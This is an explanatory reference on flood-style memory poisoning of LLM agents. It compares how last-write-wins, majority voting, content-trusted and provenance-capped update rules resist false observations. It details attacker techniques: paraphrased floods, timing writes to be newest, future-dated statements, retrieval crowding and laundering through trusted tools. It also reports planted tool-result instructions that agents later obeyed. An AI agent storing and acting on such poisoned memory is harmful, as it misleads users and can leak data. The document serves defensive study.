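# How floods of false observations poison an LLM agent's memory, and why limits set by source resist them

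## Agent memory, observation floods and an experiment with four memory rules

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions, such as reading email, editing code or searching the web, and carries them out through tools. Many agents also have a long-term memory, a store of notes kept between sessions, so that a coding assistant, for example, doesn't have to ask in each session which database the project uses. In a memory poisoning attack, the attacker gets the agent to save something false or harmful, which the agent then relies on in later sessions, when the attacker may no longer be active. A flood is the simplest form of this attack. The attacker supplies a large number of false statements, with no hidden trigger or embedded instruction, and success depends mostly on how the memory resolves contradictory notes.

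### What enters a memory, and how

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory by content. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the environment. Experience memory holds records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedural memory holds step-by-step instructions that the agent can load and follow. Flood attacks target factual memory. An observation is a single statement in factual memory that gives a value for some fact, such as "the database is PostgreSQL".

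An observation reaches the agent through a channel, such as the user's own messages, an authenticated tool, a document, an email or a web page. Its source is the person, organisation or system it originates from. One channel can carry observations from many sources; a web-search tool, for example, is a single channel for sources across the whole web.

Dash and colleagues find four mechanisms that lead an agent to write to its memory. A piece of text may tell the agent to remember something. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, may tell it to save whatever looks relevant. The agent may compress a long history into notes when its context window fills up or the session ends, which is called compaction. Or it may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only the direct instruction fixes the stored words; in the other three cases, the model judges what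 to keep. The agent can also write to memory when the user is absent. In the office deployment that Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) consider in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, an incoming email is enough to start the agent, which stores the message as a summary, a set of extracted facts, a record of useful steps or verbatim text, depending on its design.

The agent's own summaries are also a channel, but a difficult one, because the model reads the user's words, the web page and the tool output as one continuous text and may no longer be able to tell who supplied what when it writes its summary. Memory products can make this worse. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that real products turn hedged remarks into flat assertions when recording them. The agent's notes can also spread the poison. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning through memory, counts the later sessions in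 which an agent retrieves the originally planted entries separately from those in which the poison appears in other entries. So the number of false observations an attacker writes may differ from the number the memory ends up holding.

### Why a memory needs an update rule

Suppose an agent's memory holds four observations that a project uses PostgreSQL, all from trustworthy channels, such as the user and the configuration files. Then a fifth observation arrives, that the database is MongoDB. When the agent later has to write a query, it can write it for only one of the two databases. The memory therefore needs an update rule, which is the procedure that turns the five observations into a single value, the memory's current belief.

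A designer who doesn't choose a rule for conflicting observations still ends up with one. In an append-and-retrieve design, for example, the memory keeps every observation, fetches the most relevant ones for a question and lets a language model read them. If those observations contradict each other, the rule is whatever the model does with them.

The memory also can't just keep what it heard first. Projects do move from PostgreSQL to MongoDB, and a memory that ignored the announcement would be wrong from that day on. The main difficulty is that a true announcement and a false one may use exactly the same words. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), researchers poisoned an established memory benchmark with plain false statements and concluded that filters generally need some grounding outside the text to tell a false assertion from a true one. Most security work on agents has concentrated on instructions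 hidden in content, but a filter that looks for instructions won't flag "the database is MongoDB", because it contains none.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that measures of memory quality cover source trust and conflict status as well as the usual recall and coherence. That seems right, because a memory can have perfect recall of all five observations and still produce the wrong answer.

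### What the attacker can do

In the running example, the attacker adds M MongoDB observations through some channel, perhaps a web page or document that the agent will read while working. The attacker can choose their wording and number, but cannot edit or delete the four PostgreSQL observations or edit provenance, the system's own record of each observation's channel and source.

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system for several cooperating agents, keeps such a record for every memory. It contains the identifier of the agent that wrote the memory, the protocol through which it arrived, that agent's trust score at the time and a list of all later modifications. Defences that rely on source assume that an attacker controls only the text of a memory and that the system fills in the rest. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that one strict scheme for tying a record's authority to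 its origin assumes that the provenance signal is trustworthy.

Dash and colleagues assume a similar attacker with a few more restrictions. Their attacker cannot read the memory, does not know which model the agent runs on, and cannot alter the system prompt or speak as the user. This attacker can still flood the memory. It does not need to know that the store holds four PostgreSQL observations, but without that knowledge it cannot tell how large M must be.

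A large M may be unrealistic. Torres and colleagues raise this doubt about Zombie Agents, an earlier attack through malicious web pages. By their account, the attack needs the agent to store the same payload hundreds of times, so a memory with simple deduplication would defeat it. This is a good objection to attacks that use identical copies, but it is weaker against paraphrases, which a check for exact duplicates would miss. In one of the six classes of attack that Dash and colleagues describe, the attacker repeats a claim across the agent's inputs, either word for word or paraphrased, because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance when it compacts its history. Repetition may then help the attacker twice, first by getting the claim into the store and again if the update rule goes by the number of observations.

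### Floods and other kinds of memory poisoning

Work on memory poisoning began with more elaborate attacks. AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) planted entries that an agent retrieves when a query contains a chosen trigger phrase, and reported an average attack success rate above 80 percent with less than 0.1 percent of the store poisoned. In MINJA (Dong et al., 2025), the attacker used ordinary-looking queries to lead the agent to write the malicious records itself, with an injection success rate above 95 percent. Dormant poisoning plants a note that lies unused until an innocent request retrieves it. Torres and colleagues built an email attack of this kind, GhostWriter, and ran it against five agent designs. On average, about 60 percent of attacks reached activation, the stage at which a request retrieves the note.

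Torres and colleagues regard the first two attacks as impractical because the adversary needs direct access to either the memory store or the agent. A flood through web pages or documents needs neither. Each observation in a flood can also be unremarkable, whereas AgentPoison depends on a carefully optimised trigger and MINJA on a carefully steered conversation.

The boundary between floods and dormant poisoning is less clear. In one GhostWriter example, an email announces that a colleague's address has changed, the agent stores the new address, and weeks later it may send a confidential message there. The email is a false observation that gives a value for a fact, so one could call it a flood with M = 1. Against a memory that always adopts the newest statement, that single email would work as well as many. We can usefully separate the two kinds of attack by whether more copies improve the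 attacker's chances, which depends on the update rule as much as on the attack.

Success rates from these papers can't be compared directly because the papers define success differently. Dash and colleagues report an average of 50.46 percent for their attacks on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and count an attack as successful when the attacker's content, or a paraphrase of it, ends up in the store. Torres and colleagues count injection and activation separately. For a flood, the attack success rate must be defined more strictly, as the share of trials in which the memory or agent ends up with the attacker's value or action, because a false observation that is stored but loses to four true ones does no harm. Test sets have also grown, and Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,227 hand-validated cases across four attack types in *MemPoison*. But showing what happens to one belief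 as M rises requires holding everything else fixed, which a large collection of varied attacks does not do by itself.

### Four rules under a rising flood

The developer of Nous, a long-term memory described in a 2026 preprint, ran the experiment that does this most directly. For each attribute of each thing, Nous keeps a probability distribution over the possible values, rather than a line of text such as "the database is PostgreSQL". It updates the distribution by Bayes' rule whenever an observation comes in. The size of each update depends on the observation's reliability, r, a number from 0 to 1. The update gives the observed value a likelihood of r and spreads the remainder over the alternatives.

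The experiment uses synthetic data because LoCoMo, a common benchmark of long conversations, rarely tests how a memory handles conflicting facts. When the developer replaced the Bayesian update with plain last-write-wins on LoCoMo, accuracy hardly changed, because most facts in those conversations come up once or need only their latest value.

The flood experiment simulates only the belief layer, the arithmetic that turns observations into a belief. In each trial, four trusted observations first establish the true value. The attacker then adds M observations of a false value through a channel with a trust tier of 0.2. A channel's trust tier is the highest reliability its observations may receive. The developer set M at 1, 3, 10 and 50 and ran 400 trials for each combination of M and update rule.

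The experiment compared four memory rules. Last-write-wins adopts the newest observation and discards the others. The majority rule adopts the most frequent value, and in the simulation it stands in for append-and-retrieve. The content-trusted rule is a Bayesian update that uses content-inferred trust, a reliability score computed from the observation's wording. "Confirmed" raises the score, and "I think" lowers it. The provenance-capped rule uses the same update but sets r to the lower of the channel's tier and the wording score, so confident wording can never raise r above the channel's tier. A limit like this, set by provenance and applied to each observation separately, is called a per-observation cap.

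The attack success rates, in percent, were these:

| False observations (M) | Last-write-wins | Majority (append-and-retrieve) | Content-trusted | Provenance-capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Last-write-wins fails after a single false observation because that observation is the newest. The majority rule works with three false observations against four true ones, but fails when there are ten false ones. The content-trusted rule fails when false observations are phrased confidently. The capped rule works because neither phrasing nor volume can raise any one observation above 0.2.

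Every cell in the table is either 0 or 100, which suggests chance played no large part in the outcome. The table is best read as a worked calculation of what four rules do with given inputs. If the trials are treated as a sample, no successes in 400 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.75 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence (this reference's own arithmetic), but sampling error is the least important reason for caution.

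The developer also ran a control in which the simulation kept the Bayesian update but trusted the attacker's observations as much as the others. Attack success went back to 100 percent, so the protection comes from the provenance signal, and using probabilities alone does not protect a memory against a flood. The protection holds at any volume on channels with a tier of 0.5 or less, but fails once the tier rises above roughly 0.55.

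The table omits the reliability of the four trusted observations, which matters for the content-trusted column. With two candidate values, an observation of reliability r multiplies the odds in favour of its value by r/(1 − r). In a separate test, the developer's own scorer gave authoritatively worded poison a mean reliability of 0.96, which corresponds to a factor of 24. From an even start, one such statement can outweigh four equally reliable trusted observations only if each contributes a factor below about 2.2, which means a reliability below about 0.69. If the trusted observations had each had a reliability of 0.9, they would have put the odds at 6,561 to 1 for PostgreSQL. The attacker would then have needed three such statements to overturn them, so the entry for M = 1 would be 0 (these calculations are this reference's own).

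So either the trusted observations carried modest weight, or the simulation differs from this simple update, for instance by giving recent statements more weight. The developer has released the code, which should show which explanation is right. The general lesson of the column holds either way, since three confident statements are almost as easy to write as one. But it would be too strong to conclude that a single confident sentence always wins.

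The developer acknowledges other limits. An oracle assigned the trust tiers, so the simulation was told, correctly, which channel was bad and never had to work that out or verify it. The benchmarks are synthetic, and the same person built them and the memory under test. The attacker also used only the low-trust channel. An attacker could instead launder a false statement by passing it through a trusted tool so that its origin is lost. The developer describes a remedy for this but has not implemented it. The success rates are not comparable with those of AgentPoison or MINJA, which attack by other means, and the developer cites those two only to show that memory poisoning is a real threat.

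A small end-to-end demonstration goes somewhat beyond the simulation. The developer built a minimal coding assistant over one repository and varied only the memory layer, keeping the model and prompt the same. A confident but false report from the web that the project had "migrated to MongoDB" misled the append-and-retrieve version in every trial and the Nous version in none.

In the table, by contrast, the majority rule withstands one false observation and even three. A language model that reads its notes evidently does more than count them. The wording may explain the difference, since a report of a migration is consistent with the four older observations and gives a reason why they would be out of date. The majority column therefore probably makes append-and-retrieve look more resistant than it is, at least against an attacker who presents the false observation as a recent change.

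Another preprint, *Forget to Improve* (2026), varied the number of poisoned entries from two to fifteen, using a different memory and small but real language models. It concerns agents that run on a user's own device and must forget most of what they record. Without a provenance term in the score that decides what the memory keeps, attack success stayed near 80 percent at every count. With the term, it was always zero. The paper calls that zero "structural rather than statistical", because every injected entry had to pass a gate that scored it below the trust threshold. This supports the provenance-capped column of the Nous table, though the defence's own designers again built the test. It does not support the idea that attacks succeed through volume, because without the provenance term two poisoned entries did about as well as fifteen.

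## Last-write-wins: the newest statement replaces the rest

Suppose a memory has received n observations of one fact, with values v₁ to vₙ at times t₁ to tₙ. Under last-write-wins, its current belief is the value with the latest time, and the others have no influence. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026), which introduced Nous, describes this as putting all the probability on the newest value. The memory may delete the older observations or archive them, as long as the archive plays no part in choosing the current value.

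Last-write-wins comes from replicated databases, which keep copies of the same record on several machines. Two copies may accept different changes while the connection between them is down. If each copy then keeps the change with the later timestamp, both end up with the same value without further coordination. Apache Cassandra settles conflicts this way. One of the two changes is lost, which designers accept so that the copies agree. The rule only has to produce agreement, because the machines relay changes accurately and the writers are usually applications with permission to change the record. In an agent's memory, the same rule has to pick out the true value, and some of the writes come from web pages and emails.

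### How far agent memories follow the rule

Some research designs follow last-write-wins almost exactly. MemStrata, the memory in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), reduces a statement to a subject, a relation and an object where it can, such as "project, database, MongoDB". A new entry supersedes an active one if they have the same subject and relation but different objects, and MemStrata doesn't use a language model to decide this. In *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026), the last active entry in a slot replaces the older ones, though the memory keeps the original observations.

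Commercial products are harder to classify. In Mem0's original design, described in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), a language model compared each new fact with the ten most similar memories. It then added the fact, updated a memory, deleted a memory the fact contradicted, or did nothing. This was close to last-write-wins, provided the model detected the contradiction. The company has since dropped this design. According to its migration guide, *Platform*, the new algorithm adds facts but never overwrites or deletes them. An independent review of the open-source code in May 2026, also titled *Mem0*, found the same. The company's reason, given in *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), is that overwriting sometimes erased information that would have been useful later. Retrieval still ranks current information higher, so Mem0 is now an append-and-retrieve memory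 that favors recent facts.

Zep follows the rule more closely. Its engine, Graphiti, stores facts as links between entities, each with the period during which the fact held. A language model compares each new link with related older ones. If two contradict each other over the same period, Graphiti sets the old link's period to end when the new one's begins. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues write in *Zep* (2025) that Graphiti "consistently prioritizes new information" when facts conflict. According to Zep's current documentation page, *Facts*, Zep only "attempts to invalidate" the older fact, and the dates attached to a fact do not establish that it is true.

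*Ground Truth First* (2026) cites results from MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that includes a test of whether memory systems replace old facts with updated ones. On single-step questions in that test, Mem0 scored 18.0 and Zep 7.0, though the Mem0 result predates its redesign. Scores this low may mean that an attack using one false update is less reliable, but a memory that misses updates will also miss the true correction.

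### The argument for believing the newest statement

The case for the rule rests on three premises:

1. Facts change, so an old observation may no longer hold.
2. A later report can draw on everything an earlier one could, and on whatever has happened since.
3. Those who write observations report what they know.

If all three hold, the newest observation is the best guess at the current value. It is safe to assume that facts change, but less safe to assume that later reports are based on better information, even when nobody is attacking. Singh tested last-write-wins on 60 synthetic scenarios in five groups. It was right every time in the two groups where the fact changed. It was right in 42 percent of cases where the true value stayed the same amid stray errors, and in 25 percent where statements of differing reliability conflicted. Each group has only twelve scenarios if they divide evenly,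 and Singh built both the benchmark and the memory under test. Still, lower accuracy in the latter cases is to be expected, since a careless remark can easily come after a careful one.

An attacker violates the assumption that reporters are honest, which also removes the reason to favor later reports. A later report carries extra information only if its author wrote it because something had changed or because they had checked again, whereas an attacker writes late because the newest statement replaces the rest.

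*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) presents Kumiho, a memory in which each new revision supersedes the old one, and shows that it satisfies the basic postulates of AGM, a formal theory of how a rational reasoner should revise its beliefs. One of those postulates, Success, requires the revised beliefs to include the new statement. This is reasonable when writers are honest, but it also guarantees that a dishonest writer's false statement gets in. The paper also reports 97.5 percent accuracy at refusing trick questions and attributes it to a memory graph that contains no fabricated information. The graph may contain none on the benchmark, but it would after the first false write.

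Zep's *Memory security best practices* acknowledges that an attacker can store false facts and leaves the customer's application to control what enters memory, so the customer has to ensure that the stored statements are honest.

### One false write, and the race with true ones

In the running example, the memory holds four observations of PostgreSQL. Under last-write-wins, they protect the belief no better than one would, because only the latest write counts. One later observation of MongoDB is enough to replace the belief, as in the flood experiment, and another 49 right after it would change nothing further.

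The number of false writes starts to matter when honest sources keep writing, because each true write restores PostgreSQL until the next false one. Suppose true and false writes arrive independently at random, with an average of k false writes for every true one. When someone asks a question, the most recent write is false with probability k/(k + 1). The memory is therefore wrong half the time with one false write per true one, about 91 percent of the time with ten, and about 98 percent with fifty. These figures are this reference's own calculations and don't describe Singh's experiment, where all the false observations come after the true ones.

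Each additional false write helps the attacker less. One false write per true write makes the memory wrong 50% of the time, while going from ten to fifty adds only about seven percentage points. The false writes also have to be spread out. If all fifty arrive together, perhaps in one long document, the next true write replaces them all. One such burst per true write therefore leaves the memory wrong half the time, the same as a single false write would.

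Once a fact is established, honest sources may almost stop restating it. Developers don't remind a coding assistant every day that the project still uses PostgreSQL, for example, so one false write can stand for months. Chalef (2026) warns in *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning*, a post on Zep's own blog, that a single piece of poisoned content can keep influencing any session that later draws on that memory. The attack is even easier for someone who controls the timing. If the agent reads the false page during the task that needs the fact, the false value will be the newest when the agent uses it, however often honest sources wrote before.

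Deduplication could give the attacker a further advantage. MemStrata drops word-for-word repeats before it looks for conflicts. If it checks for repeats among superseded entries as well as active ones, an honest source cannot restore PostgreSQL by repeating its original sentence, while an attacker can get past the check by rewording the false claim.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the weakness

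A developer who tries last-write-wins on a standard benchmark will probably see nothing wrong with it. Singh replaced the Bayesian update in Nous with last-write-wins and tested it on three LoCoMo conversations with 385 questions. Last-write-wins scored 72.46 and the full system 69.62 when a language model graded the answers, accepting any with the right key facts. On Token-F1, a stricter score based on the words an answer shares with the reference answer, last-write-wins scored 36.27 and the full system 36.77. Each led on one measure by a small margin, so accuracy was about equal.

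LoCoMo's scarcity of contradictions is only part of the explanation. Nous was also at a disadvantage because its extraction step gave every observation the same reliability, r. With a constant r, the Bayesian update mostly follows recent and repeated values. In a separate simulation of contradictory observations, the Bayesian update scored 67.1 with constant reliability, while last-write-wins scored 73.5. When each observation's reliability matched its source, the Bayesian update scored 100 and last-write-wins scored 74.3.

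The LoCoMo test was also easier on last-write-wins than a test of the pure rule would have been. Nous gives the answering model a list of earlier values for the same attribute along with its current belief. Singh left that list on, so the model could still see values the rule had overwritten. Turning the list off while keeping the Bayesian update lowered the judge's score to 66.58, so on this benchmark keeping old values visible mattered more than weighing them properly.

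Benchmarks that do test updates can also hide the problem. If the later statement is always true, a memory system scores well by accepting whatever came last, which is the behavior an attacker needs. General recall scores also reveal little about how a system handles conflicts. By Mem0's own figures, its new algorithm scores 92.5 on LoCoMo but only 35.7 for resolving contradictions on BEAM, a benchmark with histories of a million tokens or more. Length explains part of the gap, since the overall BEAM score at one million tokens is 64.1, but contradiction resolution is still the weakest of the ten categories at that length.

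### Timestamps, version history and delay

If a memory orders observations by the dates written in them, an attacker can date a false statement years ahead so that it outranks every true statement until then. The system can prevent this by assigning timestamps on arrival. But a false statement still wins if the attacker writes last, because its timestamp is correctly the newest.

Relying on arrival times can also make old information look new. A guide to Graphiti hosted by Mintlify gives the example of a podcast from January 2024 that the system processes in March 2025. Going by arrival time alone, the system would treat the podcast's contents as the latest news, so Graphiti lets the application supply the recording date. Zep also reads dates from the text, so for "started working at Acme one week ago" it sets the start of the fact a week earlier. This is useful when the text is honest, but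 it gives whoever wrote the text some control over the dates. *LEDGER* (2026), another memory design, avoids this by treating a value as valid from the time someone states it, so it cannot recover the real date of a change reported late.

With version history, a person who discovers the attack can reinstate the old PostgreSQL entry, but the current belief stays false until someone checks it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the agent will. The study gave sixteen language models a scenario with six memories and let them check only two records. One memory stated a constraint that a newer record had withdrawn. The models inspected the evidence behind that memory in about one episode in five, and roughly three quarters of their decisions followed the outdated constraint. Requiring them to use one of the two checks on the right record removed most of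 these errors, but the experimenters had to know which record mattered. The scenario was designed for the study and involved an outdated memory rather than an attack, but it does show that a link to the evidence is of little use if the model doesn't follow it.

Showing the model every version of a fact can also lead to errors. In *Ground Truth First*'s own evaluation, a memory that displayed superseded entries as separate dated links got 72 of 81 questions right, against 79 for one that told the history in running prose. The paper attributes the difference to the stale values that the links put in front of the model. Hiding the old value helps when the latest statement is true, but the model needs that value when the latest statement is false. Deliberate repairs can also fail, and *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, includes among its failure types corrections that don't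 take effect and repairs that remove harmless content along with the false.

A delay before overwriting would keep PostgreSQL as the current value for a set period after the MongoDB statement arrives, and cancel the change if anyone contradicts it in that time. This would defeat an attacker who plants a statement just before the agent needs the fact. A statement planted earlier would be cancelled only if an honest source restated the fact during the delay. If honest sources restate it once a month on average, at random times, the chance of that is about 3 percent for a one-day delay and 21 percent for a one-week delay (this reference's own arithmetic). The delay would also leave the agent with the wrong value for a day or a week after every real migration. Worse, an attacker could block a real move to MongoDB by restating PostgreSQL whenever an honest source announces it.

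*DuplexLedger* (2026), a benchmark for speech agents that listen while they talk, uses a gate instead of a waiting period. A newer statement about the same item replaces the old one only if the system classifies it as an update and its score passes a threshold. This stops a passing mention of MongoDB from overwriting PostgreSQL. But "the project has migrated to MongoDB" has the form of an update, so the gate will stop it only if the score depends on something the attacker can't write. A small open-source memory system documented in *Conflicting and Contradictory Memories* automatically applies last-write-wins to project facts only when the newer fact is trusted, and leaves risky conflicts for a person to review. This limits the rule to cases where the source is plausibly honest, provided the system can tell which channels to trust.

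## Majority voting and append-and-retrieve: repetition treated as evidence

A majority memory keeps every observation of a fact and takes the most common value as its current belief, regardless of the order in which the observations arrived. Against four true observations of PostgreSQL, three false observations of MongoDB lose, four tie and five win. An attacker facing n true observations needs n + 1 false ones, or n if the memory settles ties in favor of the newer value. The flood experiment tested three false observations and then ten, on either side of this threshold, so the majority rule's failure rate jumps from 0 to 100 percent.

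Majority voting is safer than last-write-wins against a stray error or a single false statement. But an attacker needs only one more false observation for each additional true one, and software can write hundreds of statements as easily as five.

The rule is also slow to accept real changes. If the project does move to MongoDB, the memory keeps PostgreSQL as the current value until it has received five observations of the new database. A designer could require a wider margin, such as twice as many observations for the new value as for the old. An attacker would then need more false observations, but a true correction would need just as many additional observations.

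### The jury theorem and what a flood does to it

The classic argument for counting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability p, and their votes are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is then right with probability

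P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as n grows. With p = 0.6, a single voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of five 68 percent and a majority of 101 about 98 percent (we calculated these and the other figures in this subsection for this reference), so many mediocre witnesses can be more reliable than one good witness.

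The same assumptions determine how strongly a given count supports an answer. Each independent vote multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 when p = 0.6. Votes on opposite sides cancel, so only the margin matters. With ten observations of MongoDB and four of PostgreSQL, the margin is six and the odds are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, for MongoDB. But if one person wrote all ten MongoDB observations, they count as one vote. PostgreSQL then leads four to one, and the odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, in its favor.

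This calculation is the Bayesian update from the flood experiment with the same reliability for every observation, which makes it equivalent to a majority vote. That helps explain why Singh's control, which trusted the attacker's observations as much as the others, failed completely.

A flood also violates the assumption that each voter does better than chance, because the attacker is wrong on purpose. Honest voters can outnumber some false votes, but fewer than the size of their group suggests. If 100 independent writers are each right 60 percent of the time, about 60 name PostgreSQL and 40 name MongoDB, so adding 20 false votes for MongoDB would produce a tie on average. If each writer is right 90 percent of the time, a tie would take about 80 false votes.

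Honest observations often aren't independent either. The four PostgreSQL notes may all come from one configuration file that the agent read in four sessions, and if that file was out of date, all four are wrong. Counting sources instead of statements would come closer to meeting Condorcet's conditions, provided that an attacker can't easily invent sources.

### How a consistent minority wins

A memory that counts statements must first group those that mean the same thing. Suppose the four true observations give the database as "PostgreSQL", "Postgres 15", "psql" and "a Postgres server". A memory that compares text counts these as four different values with one vote each. Two identical false observations of MongoDB then win, so the attacker needs only two instead of five.

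Sharma (2026, *SMSR*) found this problem while building a defense against memory poisoning. The defense fetches a pool of up to 20 memories relevant to the question, draws five at random and has a language model answer from those five. It repeats the draw until it has five answers, then returns the most common one. A single false memory should be missing from most draws. But the false claim is specific, so the poisoned answers use nearly the same words each time, while the wording of the clean answers varies. In Sharma's example, two draws produce the false answer and three produce clean answers in three different wordings, so the false answer wins with two votes against one for each clean wording.

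Sharma tested the defense on 15 questions about the policies of a fictional company, with ten legitimate memories and one false one. When the vote compared the text of the answers, the false answer won on 14 questions. When Sharma sorted the same answers by verdict (correct, malicious or neither), it won on only two, or 13 percent. That was lower than usual, since the rate over 30 repetitions was 37.8 percent. Sharma didn't repeat the text vote, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but sorting by verdict clearly helped because both counts used the same answers.

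The clean answers in this test were often different ways of saying "I don't know", so the result doesn't show false answers beating a majority of correct ones. Correct answers also vary in wording, though, and can split a vote in the same way. The fix may also be harder to apply in practice, because a judge that labels answers correct or malicious needs the correct answers in advance. A deployed system would have to group answers by meaning instead.

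Sharma's results also show that the attack's success depends strongly on the false memories' share of the pool, which a flood increases. If five memories are drawn at random from a pool of eleven that contains one false memory, the false one is included 45 percent of the time. The attack succeeded 37.8 percent of the time with that pool, 8.0 percent when the store held 20 legitimate memories, and 92.7 percent with three false memories and ten legitimate ones.

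### Retrieval: how copies crowd out true records

A flood can succeed at either stage of an append-and-retrieve memory, the search or the reading, even though neither involves a formal vote. The search fetches a fixed number of records, usually those whose embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) are closest to the question's.

Suppose the store holds 54 equally relevant records, four true and 50 false, and the search fetches ten of them. The chance that it misses all four true records is

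(44 × 43 × 42 × 41) / (54 × 53 × 52 × 51) ≈ 0.43.

In 43 percent of cases, then, the model sees no sign of disagreement, and no amount of care in reading will help it. On average it sees 0.74 true records, and it can never see more than four beside six false ones. Fetching 20 records instead of ten lowers the chance of missing all four to 15 percent, but an attacker who doubles the flood to 100 raises it to 66 percent with ten fetched. With only ten false records in the store, the chance is one in 1,001. (All of these figures are this reference's own arithmetic.)

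Paraphrases of one sentence have similar embeddings, so a real search tends to rank them together, either above or below the true records, rather than picking at random among equally relevant records. The attacker can try to get the whole group ranked above the true records, which nobody has tuned to rank highly. Torres and colleagues describe a way to do this without access to the agent. The attacker scores a draft by its average embedding similarity to prompts a user is likely to write, drawing topics from a public collection of emails.

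How much of this reaches the model depends on the memory product. *MemoryDojo* compared five of them by planting a single malicious instruction in a tool result and following it through later tasks. This was not a flood, but the test did show where different designs lose or keep what they read. The figures below, in percent, are for an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna on tasks within one field, such as banking or travel:

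| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks where the agent obeyed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 |

A-MEM searches whole session notes, and Memora can follow links from a fact back to the original episode, so both often return the planted instruction. Graphiti also stores the episode but returns short facts about relations between entities. In one banking run, those facts left out the instruction even though the store contained it word for word. Mem0 extracts facts before storing anything, which probably explains why it lost the instruction so often. A false observation such as "The database is MongoDB" might be retrieved from Graphiti and Mem0 more often than the instruction was, because it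 is already the kind of short fact they return.

*MemoryDojo* also filled the memories with about 50 harmless conversations before planting the instruction, this time with tasks from several fields. Every system then retrieved the instruction less often than in the same setting without the conversations. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7 to 7.9 percent, and its agent never obeyed the instruction in a later task. Honest records can therefore crowd out false ones too, which gives an attacker a reason to plant more copies in a well-used memory. The paper leaves the effect of several copies to future work.

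### Reading: how models weigh repeated text

If true and false records both reach the model, the outcome depends on how it weighs them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied this in 13 open-weight models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions of fictional people, places and organizations, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. The descriptions in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each model had to choose between two equally plausible values.

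The researchers first recorded the probability a model gave to each answer when neither description had a source. They then attributed the descriptions to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users or private individuals and measured how much the probabilities changed. They tested every pair of descriptions in both orders to cancel out any preference for position. Eleven of the 13 models favored descriptions attributed to government agencies or newspapers over those attributed to social media users or private individuals.

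To test repetition, the researchers set a government agency against social media in three ways:

- Two different users gave the same value in two separate tables.
- Two different users gave the same value in one table that named them both.
- One user gave the same value in two identical tables.

By Condorcet's reasoning, two users should count equally whether they appear in separate tables or share one, and one user repeated in two tables should count for less. But two users in separate tables moved the models' preference by 34 points on average, and one user repeated in two tables moved it by 30. In both cases all the models came to prefer the social media value. Two users sharing a table moved it by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government value. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many users it came from.

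Repeating a value without any source had the same effect. The models preferred a value with a named source to one without, but repeating the unsourced value reversed this preference. An append-and-retrieve memory that gives its model sentences without their sources may be especially vulnerable, because repetition had its strongest effect when neither value had a source.

Schuster and colleagues instructed models to assess the credibility of sources and disregard simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original preferences. Retraining Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models, worked better. They trained a copy to give the same answers with a repeated table as the original gave without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 points to 9.55, in the comparison between a government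 source and no source. The retrained model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government in that comparison. The reduction was 78.3 percent in the comparison between government and social media. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement extended to other kinds of source.

The experiment shows that labeling each memory with its source isn't enough if the model can decide how much weight to give the labels. The figures don't measure how often a flood would succeed, because the researchers built the test themselves, repeated the text only once and had the models choose without reasoning first. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

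### Why one migration report can beat four older notes

In the simulation, a majority of four withstands one false observation, but a single confident report of a migration misled Singh's append-and-retrieve coding assistant every time. A short calculation shows why a reader can be right to believe the report over four older notes if it takes the report as news of a change.

Let c be the probability that the project has migrated since the last of the four older notes. Let h be the probability that a migration report appears if it has, and f the probability that one appears if it hasn't. The odds that the project now uses MongoDB are then

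c × h / ((1 − c) × f).

The formula leaves out the four notes. They were true when written, whether or not a migration came later, so no number of them would be evidence against one. With c at 5 percent, h at 50 percent and f at 1 percent, the odds are about 2.6 to 1 in favor of the migration, so believing the report is reasonable. But if the report came through a channel where such a report is equally likely with or without a migration, f is also 50 percent and the odds are 1 to 19, the same as before the report arrived. A reader who doesn't know the channel can't tell which value of f to use. (The formula and figures are this reference's own.)

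Singh's synthetic scenarios offer some support for this explanation. One method chose the most frequent value, and another gave a capable language model all the statements in order. Their accuracy, in percent, was:

| Type of scenario | Most frequent value | Model reading every statement |
|---|---|---|
| Stable value with stray errors | 100 | 75 |
| Conflict between statements of differing reliability | 0 | 83 |
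| Clear change | 83 | 100 |
| Recent change | 0 | 100 |

The model followed every real change, including the recent ones that counting always missed. It did worse than counting when the value was stable and the contrary statements were errors, presumably because it sometimes mistook an error for a real change. The single-statement attack exploits the model's tendency to accept new information, which also makes the model useful when projects migrate.

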